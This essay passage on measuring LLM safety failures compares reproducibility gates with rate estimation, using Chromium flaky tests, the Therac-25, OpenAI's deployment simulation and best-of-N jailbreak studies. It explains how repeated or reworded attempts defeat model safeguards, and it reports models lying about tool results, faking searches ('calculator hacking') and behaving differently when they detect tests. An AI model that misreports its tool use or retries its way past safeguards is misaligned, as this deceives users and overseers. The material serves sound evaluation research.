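If a failure in conventional software disappears on the second try, the engineer has good reason to suspect the test equipment. That inference is weaker for language models, even at a temperature of zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. The outputs were identical 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

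Ordinary programs can be inconsistent too. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same version of a program, often because of timing or a shortage of memory. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied how the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, deal with such tests. Chromium runs about 200,000 automated tests on each new build. When a test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. It follows a 5-of-5 rule, blocking the build only if every rerun fails. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and ignores the failure.

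Chromium could hardly function without a rule that failures must repeat. Haben and colleagues collected results from 10,000 consecutive builds between March and December 2022, and every build had at least one flaky test, meaning one that failed and then passed when rerun. If a single failure had been enough to block a build, none of the 10,000 would have passed. Because the system reran failed tests, it blocked 2,415. It recorded 1.83 million flaky failures and only 17,171 failures that repeated every time.

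Reruns take a lot of computing time, so researchers have built models that predict from the wording of a test's code whether the test is flaky. Haben and colleagues trained one on the first 8,000 builds and tested it on the last 2,000. When it labeled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2 percent of the time. But it also labeled as flaky 1,768 (76.2 percent) of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults. Both figures are possible because flaky failures outnumbered the others by about 94 to one. A program that labeled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9 percent of the time and missed every fault.

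When Haben and colleagues trained the predictor on individual failures instead of whole tests, the share of real faults it missed fell to 20.3 percent. But judging by its published accuracy, it also raised about 19,000 false alarms, up from 2,435. Defenders of a gate worry that developers who had to investigate all of those might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

A history of flakiness also turned out to be a poor reason to ignore a test. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in at least one build, 38.3 percent were flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 blocked builds, every test that caught a fault had a history of flakiness. If Chromium's developers had switched off their flaky tests, they would have had no warning of the faults in those builds.

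The 76.2 percent figure describes the predictor's mistakes, not those of the rerun rule. The study can't show how many real faults the rule missed, because Haben and colleagues counted a failure as a real fault only if the test failed every rerun. By that definition, an intermittent fault counts as flaky. If a code change makes a feature crash half the time, a test that has failed once has a 3 percent chance of failing all five reruns and blocking the build.

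One of the paper's examples may be a failure of this type. A test that printed an oversized graphic timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds on the next try, and the system labeled it flaky. Chromium's developers found that the test used so much memory that it intermittently crashed the process that handles graphics. The crash was real, although the test was arguably unreasonable. In this case, someone opened a bug report, so the flaky label did not end the investigation.

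### The Therac-25

The history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how much engineers gain when they reproduce a fault and how dangerous it can be to feel reassured when they try and fail. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a series of massive overdoses at North American clinics between 1985 and 1987. In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

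The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a small switch that helped the computer track the position of a turntable, which moved equipment into the path of the beam. Its engineers deliberately created the suspected switch error, found real weaknesses in the design and corrected them. AECL then told hospitals that the new system was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude," although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely explanation, in which case the engineers had reproduced a different fault from the one that injured the patient.

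AECL's safety claim misled other hospitals. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns in December 1985, the staff did not believe the machine could be responsible. The hospital's physicist later cited AECL's figure as the reason.

On March 21, 1986, a Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, stopped during a treatment and displayed the message "Malfunction 54." The patient felt as if he had received an electric shock. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message, and one reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. An outside firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, it displayed the same message and gave an overdose to another patient, who died on May 1. The first patient died five months after his accident.

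The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Before both accidents, she had selected X-ray mode by mistake and quickly changed it to electron mode. After much effort, they discovered that the error depended on the speed of the change. If the operator edited the settings fast enough, part of the software missed the correction, and the turntable's position no longer matched the beam. An AECL engineer tried to reproduce the error the next day and failed until Hager explained how fast he had to type. AECL then measured the dose at 25,000 rads and, four days after the second accident, filed a report with the FDA.

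Hager's work strongly supports the view that engineers need to be able to trigger a fault. He could measure the dose and convince the manufacturer only after he had learned to produce the error at will. But the day of clean tests in March was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the engineers had not recreated the condition that triggered the fault. The machine's earlier record of treating more than 500 patients in Tyler over two years without a serious accident was also misleading, because the operator had become a faster typist with experience. A tester who resets an AI agent's inbox and repeats the instruction can also miss the condition that caused a leak.

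AECL could also have made the machine safer before anyone reproduced the fault. After the Hamilton accident and before the accidents in Tyler, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and the clinic's lawyer and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one. AECL did not install it. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but also separate protective circuits. At the University of Chicago, where students learned to use a Therac-20, the error tripped breakers and blew fuses up to three times a week, but the circuits kept the beam from turning on.

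## The case for measuring rates and multiplying by use

A day of clean tests on the Therac-25 gave the hospital in Tyler almost no information about how many more overdoses would follow. Critics of reproducibility gates want evaluators to estimate the number of future failures directly. They argue that every failure has a rate, and that the harm it does depends on the rate, on how much people use the system and on how bad each failure is. Evaluators would then ask how often a failure happens instead of whether it reproduces, and they would report one that occurs once in 500 runs as 0.2 percent.

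### From a rate to a number of failures

*Exposure* is the number of runs that real use will produce over a stated period. With an exposure of M runs and a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures is M × p. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

When the failure rate p is small, the probability of at least one failure in M uses is close to 1 − e^(−Mp), which reaches about 95 percent when the expected number of failures, Mp, is three. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic to estimate a 95 percent upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n trials with no failures.

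The table covers two cases. The first is a hypothetical company whose inbox agent sorts 200 inboxes once a week, or 10,400 runs a year. The second is ChatGPT, which was receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Today's figure is probably higher, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion.

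| Failure rate | Company: expected failures a year | Company: chance of at least one | ChatGPT: expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | over 99.9% | 25 million |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | over 99.9% | 2.5 million |
| 0.01% | 1.04 | 65% | 250,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.10 | 9.9% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 250 |

A 1-of-10 rule would almost certainly discard a thinly spread failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time, even though the company will more likely than not see that failure within a year.

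If failures cluster, multiplying the average rate by use still gives the correct expected number of failures, but the chance of at least one failure calculated from that rate is wrong. Suppose the leak affects only 1 percent of companies, perhaps because of an unusual invoice template, and happens there in 1 percent of runs. The average rate is still 0.01 percent, and the expected number is still 1.04 leaks per company per year. But only about 1 percent of companies will have any leaks, and those will have about 104 each.

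To account for severity, the expected number of failures can be multiplied by the cost of each one. If a leaked contract costs the company $10,000 and happens in 0.01 percent of runs, the expected cost is $10,400 a year. If a wrong invoice total costs $5 and happens in 1 percent of runs, the expected cost is $520 a year. When each rate is the same on every prompt, a 1-of-10 rule is about 96 times more likely to confirm the invoice error than the leak. For most AI harms, such dollar figures would be guesses. When a single event would be intolerable, the chance of at least one is more useful than an average.

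### Sampling each prompt a hundred times

Most safety benchmarks send each prompt to a model only once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled each prompt up to 100 times. The method (APST) takes its name from electronics, where engineers run components at high heat or voltage to make the weak ones fail sooner. APST stresses a language model by repeating a prompt many times, sometimes with slight changes or at a higher temperature setting.

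Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organized around risk categories found in regulations and policies. Five prompts came from each of 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all old or small by current standards. Each model first answered every prompt three times at a temperature of zero, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

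With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100, Gemma failed 19.5 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 percent. For every 100,000 requests of the same kind, that is about 19,500 failures against 7,800. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
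| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were answers that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request. The judge had to mark these as failures even if they gave no dangerous help. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish.

Extra sampling can't explain why the two models looked so similar at first. On a fixed set of prompts, three samples and 100 samples give the same failure rate on average, and 100 just makes the estimate less noisy. The benchmark score gives full credit for a safe answer and half credit for a failure to refuse. Scoring Gemma's 9,000 temperature-zero answers this way gives about 0.88, well below 0.978. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the two stages probably scored answers differently.

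A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), supports this suspicion. It reports that models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates. But the failure rates at the three-sample stage were already about 7 to 11 percent for three models and 31.9 percent for the fourth. An evaluator who had reported those rates instead of a benchmark score would have seen a large difference without further sampling.

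Repeated sampling is more useful for finding which prompts fail intermittently. A prompt that fails 5 percent of the time will usually show no failures in three samples, but will almost always show at least one in 100. In Broadwater's tests, every model had fewer failure-free prompts when each prompt was sampled more times. Fifty answers to each of 225 prompts would cost only about 95 cents per model, compared with 6 cents for three answers each.

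Broadwater finds that most estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and the first paper suggests that evaluators could stop at that point. Stopping then is risky when failures are rare. If a prompt fails 1 percent of the time, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 samples will contain no failures and the estimate will settle at zero.

These rates also can't be multiplied by a service's total traffic. Broadwater's prompts all probe safety risks, so 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries would apply only to a service whose users send nothing but such prompts. The rates can also vary unexpectedly with temperature. GPT-OSS failed about 8 percent of the time at temperature zero but only about 3 percent at 0.8.

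### Replaying real conversations

To estimate a rate that applies to ordinary use, an evaluator needs prompts in the proportions that users send them. OpenAI has such prompts in its logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the company uses them to forecast a new model's behavior. The method, called Deployment Simulation, became public in June 2026.

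The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed identifying information. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and the unreleased model writes the next response. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and a grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each response for the known kinds. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real responses from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. A single flagged response counts, so the method has no reproducibility gate.

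Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The grader tracked 20 categories of bad behavior. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

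Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognize them as a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind, although they came after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

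The most favorable result comes from 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in seven.

However, a developer doesn't know before a release which changes will be large. Over all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. In the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times, little better than guessing. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts, each method got seven of nine directions right, although the simulation was right about all four large changes and the difficult prompts about only two.

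Forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15. The worst errors were much larger. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

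| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that the rate of this behavior would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Over 100 million responses, a developer relying on the forecast would have expected 1,700 cases and seen 35,200.

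Sampling error can't explain this. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 from roughly 200,000 conversations rests on three or four responses, but the true rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. To check, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own real traffic inside the simulation, so that any gap from the live rates had to come mainly from the simulated environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause, a difference in the software that generates responses.

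Overall, the simulation did no better than a forecast that GPT-5.4 would simply repeat GPT-5.2's rates. The registered test scored each forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of failures among N real responses and a lower score is better. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviors dominate this score. The simulation's success with lying about tools and its failure with fabricated facts were the largest differences in either direction, and they nearly canceled out.

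The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one. A developer who already measures its current model's rates has a good forecast for categories whose rates change less.

### How rare a failure the simulation can detect

The *detection floor* is the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size is likely to reveal. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It used roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three older releases, and a sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs at a rate of one in 200,000.

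The lowest rate that an audit can reliably detect is higher for misbehavior that nobody is tracking. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 responses. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 percent for each type. A type must then have a rate of at least 0.00286 percent, or about 20 expected cases, to have a 99.5 percent chance of appearing at least ten times. The rule of three would give a limit about one-seventh as high, but it assumes that one case is enough for someone to notice.

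The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but a behavior just below the floor could still occur about 70,000 times in a day of 2.5 billion messages. There is also little evidence that the audit detects what it should. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behavior, and the researchers already knew about it.

Agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on files, websites and other systems that change. A developer also can't safely give an unreleased agent access to a real inbox to test for leaks. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator could also consult the original session, the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the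 simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent without those resources. They also forecast GPT-5.5's behavior in such sessions, but didn't compare the forecasts with outcomes.

### A version for outsiders

Only a developer can replay its own private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

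Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seeing a model's private reasoning helps a grader spot deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

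In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They calculate that a behavior needs a rate of about 0.003 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. They also report that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned conduct, which include those six. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

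Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehavior in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings closely matched. It may therefore be possible to learn something about dangerous behavior from ordinary conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as weak refusals and made-up facts. If so, neither ranking is much use for judging rare, serious failures.

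### Changing traffic, unreliable graders and very rare failures

A model's overall failure rate depends on the mix of prompts it receives, which changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use in data that ended in July 2025. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of legal questions and 0.01 percent of everything else. If legal questions grow from 1 to 5 percent of traffic, the overall failure rate triples, although the model hasn't changed.

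Williams and colleagues similarly found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. They suggest using only the most recent conversations. An evaluator can also report a separate rate for each kind of request, which lets others recalculate the total for their own traffic. Neither remedy works for a use that doesn't exist yet, or for an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds.

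Judging errors are a more serious problem when failures are rare. If a judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good responses, the measured rate is

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true failure rate is 0.01 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good responses will give a measured rate of about 0.11 percent, eleven times the true rate. If the developer then cuts the true rate by a factor of ten, the measured rate will fall by only about 7 percent. Supporters of a gate can fairly say that multiplying the measured rate by billions of messages mostly counts the judge's mistakes.

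The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts doesn't answer this objection, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, and any consistent error would appear in both. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect. Broadwater checked 100 of 72,620 judged answers by hand. Evaluators can correct a measured rate if they know s and f, but for a failure this rare they need to know f very precisely.

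Direct counting doesn't help much with the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Such a failure could still happen about 250 times a day on ChatGPT. The researchers propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for such cases.

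## The case for counting a single success when attackers can retry

Multiplying a failure rate by ordinary traffic can badly understate the risk from an attacker, who chooses the prompt, tries again after each refusal and stops at the first useful answer. If that answer contains instructions for a weapon, the attacker has them even if the model refused the previous 99 times. Some critics of reproducibility gates therefore want one success to count as a finding, whether or not the same prompt ever works again.

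Their preferred measure is the *attack success rate at N*, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If request number i has a chance θᵢ of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the expected rate over K requests is

ASR(N) = (1/K) Σ [1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ], for i = 1 to K

The rate θᵢ is defined per request, not per prompt, because an attacker may reword the request each time. A request counts if even one answer is harmful, whereas Consistency for Attack Success excludes any request that receives a benign verdict.

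### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

Much of the later research builds on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old. The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark to a model up to 10,000 times, with small random variations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6 percent) when they asked once in plain wording, and to 124 (78 percent) when they made up to 10,000 attempts at each.

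| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A judge model screened the outputs, and the researchers then read every flagged one. Without that step, the results would mean little, because more retries produce more false flags as well as more real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless outputs will report a false success for 9.5 percent of requests after 100 attempts, and for nearly all of them after 10,000.

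Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. A stricter standard can greatly reduce the number of successes. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on three small open models protected by the same defense. At least one attempt succeeded for 67, 22 and 15 of the requests on the three models. When they counted only answers with operationally useful details, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1.

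### Sending a successful prompt again

After finding a prompt that worked, Hughes and colleagues sent it another 100 times. Across text, images and audio, such prompts worked again only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 of these prompts and keeps only those that work in at least 5 of 10 tries. If each prompt has exactly a 20 percent chance of working on each try, about three will pass. The evaluator will discard the other 97 or so, although each has already produced a harmful answer that a person has read.

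An average of 20 percent doesn't guarantee that result, because some prompts are more repeatable than others. If a third of them work again 60 percent of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 20 percent, but about 28 of the 100 will pass. The average also varies by model, with successful text prompts working again 46 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If every prompt worked again 46 percent of the time, 52 of 100 would pass.

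These repeat rates are low for a gate, but they are much higher than they would be if every wording of a request were equally likely to succeed. If a request succeeded on 1 percent of attempts and every wording had the same chance, a successful prompt would work again only 1 percent of the time. A repeat rate near 50 percent could arise if about 2 percent of the wordings worked half the time and the others never did. The failures in this experiment were therefore fairly concentrated in a small share of wordings, and a lenient gate such as a 1-of-10 rule would have kept many of them.

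An attacker doesn't need a prompt to work twice, as long as the search keeps finding new ones. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, the search was much more reproducible than the prompts it found. They repeated it on GPT-4o mini with different random variations and ranked the requests by how many attempts each had needed. The rankings from separate searches had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. An evaluator who wants a repeatable finding could rerun the whole search on the same request instead of one prompt.

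Rerunning one prompt can also miss failures that an attacker would find by rewording it. Over 500 attempts on each of three models, varying the wording succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording did.

### Two defenses with similar losses

Zhang and colleagues compared two defenses for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The first stopped 99.8 percent of single attempts and the second 95.6 percent, so attempts got through the second about 22 times as often. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the first had failed at least once on 12 requests and the second on 10.

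The distribution of the successes explains this. In 10,000 attempts, about 20 got past the stronger-looking defense. They were spread across 12 requests, so attempts on each of those requests succeeded fewer than two times in 100 on average. About 440 attempts got past the other defense, an average of 44 for each of the ten requests on which it failed.

Under a 5-of-10 rule, a prompt with a 44 percent success rate has a 47 percent chance of passing, while one with a rate under 2 percent almost never passes. The evaluator would report several failures of one defense and probably none of the other, although an attacker who kept retrying would do about equally well against both.

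The design of the defenses may explain the difference. In the defense with thinly spread failures, the model itself assesses each request before answering. That assessment is also random, so every retry gives the attacker another chance at a favorable verdict. The other defense uses a separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate screening that always gives the same verdict on the same text, although they did not measure how much this would slow a service or how many harmless requests it would block.

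### How success grows with more attempts

If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. The overall success rate across many requests rises much more slowly. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41 percent at 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance per attempt, the rate would have reached 99.5 percent at 1,000 attempts, but it reached only 63 percent.

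Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the gap to differences between requests. Easy requests succeed early, so hard ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose, for example, that requests are divided equally into four groups, with success rates of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent per attempt.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | All requests |
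|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding as attempts increase roughly a hundredfold. Because the groups make this shift at different numbers of attempts, the total rises by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase.

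Hughes and colleagues found that their totals followed a *power law*, a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

−log ASR(N) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants for each model. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the share of requests with rates near θ is roughly proportional to θᵇ⁻¹ as θ approaches zero, the total follows a power law with exponent b for large N. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. A smaller b means that more requests have rates close to zero, so extra attempts help less.

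They checked this on the data from the 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. On most models, the success rates for individual requests also had the long tail near zero that a power law requires. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request to it succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in its overall success rate, which was faster than a power law.

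The published numbers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit the curve well. With natural logarithms, −log ASR fell about 47 percent, from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.467 at 1,000. Another 47 percent fall would give a success rate of 78.2 percent at 10,000 attempts, close to the published 78.0 percent. This checks the curve's shape but is not a true forecast, because the figures for fewer attempts come from resampling the same experiment. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 1,000 text attempts, their predictions for 10,000 were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

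### The Beta model

The Beta distribution is a common way to describe how rates vary between requests. It is a family of curves over the range 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). When α is small, many of the rates are close to zero.

Suppose each request's rate θ comes from this distribution and the attempts on a request are independent. To get the share of all requests that survive N attempts, one averages (1 − θ)ᴺ over the distribution:

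∫ (1 − θ)ᴺ × θᵅ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β) dθ, from 0 to 1

The Beta function B(α, β) is the constant that makes the distribution's total probability equal 1. Combining the two powers of (1 − θ) gives another integral of the same form, with β + N in place of β. The success rate is therefore

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

For large N, the share of surviving requests falls in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, which is again a power law. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this result to forecast the success rate at N attempts from a smaller number n:

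ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)ᵅ

If attacks have succeeded on 30 percent of requests after 100 attempts each and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 65 percent. Estimating α involves counting the successes on each request and finding the distribution most likely to produce those counts.

Forecasts for 1,000 attempts per request, based on results from 100, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. Either error is small enough to make the forecast useful, and a simpler method was off by 12.04 points. But the forecasts cover only a tenfold increase in attempts, and Feng and colleagues warn that α and β apply only to a particular set of requests, attack and judge. An evaluator who changes any of these has to estimate α and β again.

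Under this model, an attack that looks weaker on one attempt can also be the more dangerous one. If attack A always succeeds on 5 percent of requests and never on the rest, its success rate stays at 5 percent however many times the attacker retries. If attack B has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt at any request, its success rate reaches 14 percent after 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack against GPT-4.1 mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

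### Doubts about the power law

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not constant. He tested small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) on up to 400 harmful prompts, with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt on two of the models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of surviving prompts by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99 percent at an exponent of 2.

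This drift would occur if fewer prompts had rates very near zero than the Beta model assumes. Biroli uses a distribution in which the logarithm of a prompt's rate follows a bell curve. He fitted it to 100 variations of each prompt and predicted the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000 variations. On the two models tested, his predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by about 1.7 and 2.

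Other researchers had reported that growth eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in a test set. Once attacks have succeeded on every prompt but the hardest, the curve depends only on the chance that every attempt on that prompt has failed, which falls exponentially. A larger set would probably include an even harder prompt, which would delay that stage. The same happens in the four-group example, where only the 0.01 percent group is left after 10,000 attempts.

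Some prompts may never yield. When Biroli used stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 prompts survived every attempt. If a share z of requests has a rate of exactly zero, the Beta formula needs a ceiling:

ASR(N) = (1 − z) × [1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)]

If 43 of the 400 prompts were permanently safe, the overall success rate could never exceed 89 percent. But 10,000 attempts without a success show only, with 95 percent confidence, that a prompt's success rate is below 0.03 percent. For one model, Biroli's fitted curve predicts that the hardest prompt would succeed after about 20,000 attempts, so at least some of the prompts that haven't succeeded may need more tries.

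It is unclear how far these results apply to large commercial models. The older data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits a fixed exponent well between 100 and 10,000 attempts, but the data from Biroli's small models clearly does not. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a standard curve covering all success rates from 0 to 100 percent fitted poorly, because on most models even the easiest request had a rate below a ceiling such as 1 or 10 percent. The choice of curve matters most when an evaluator forecasts far beyond the number of attempts made.

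### From one attempt to 100 on current models

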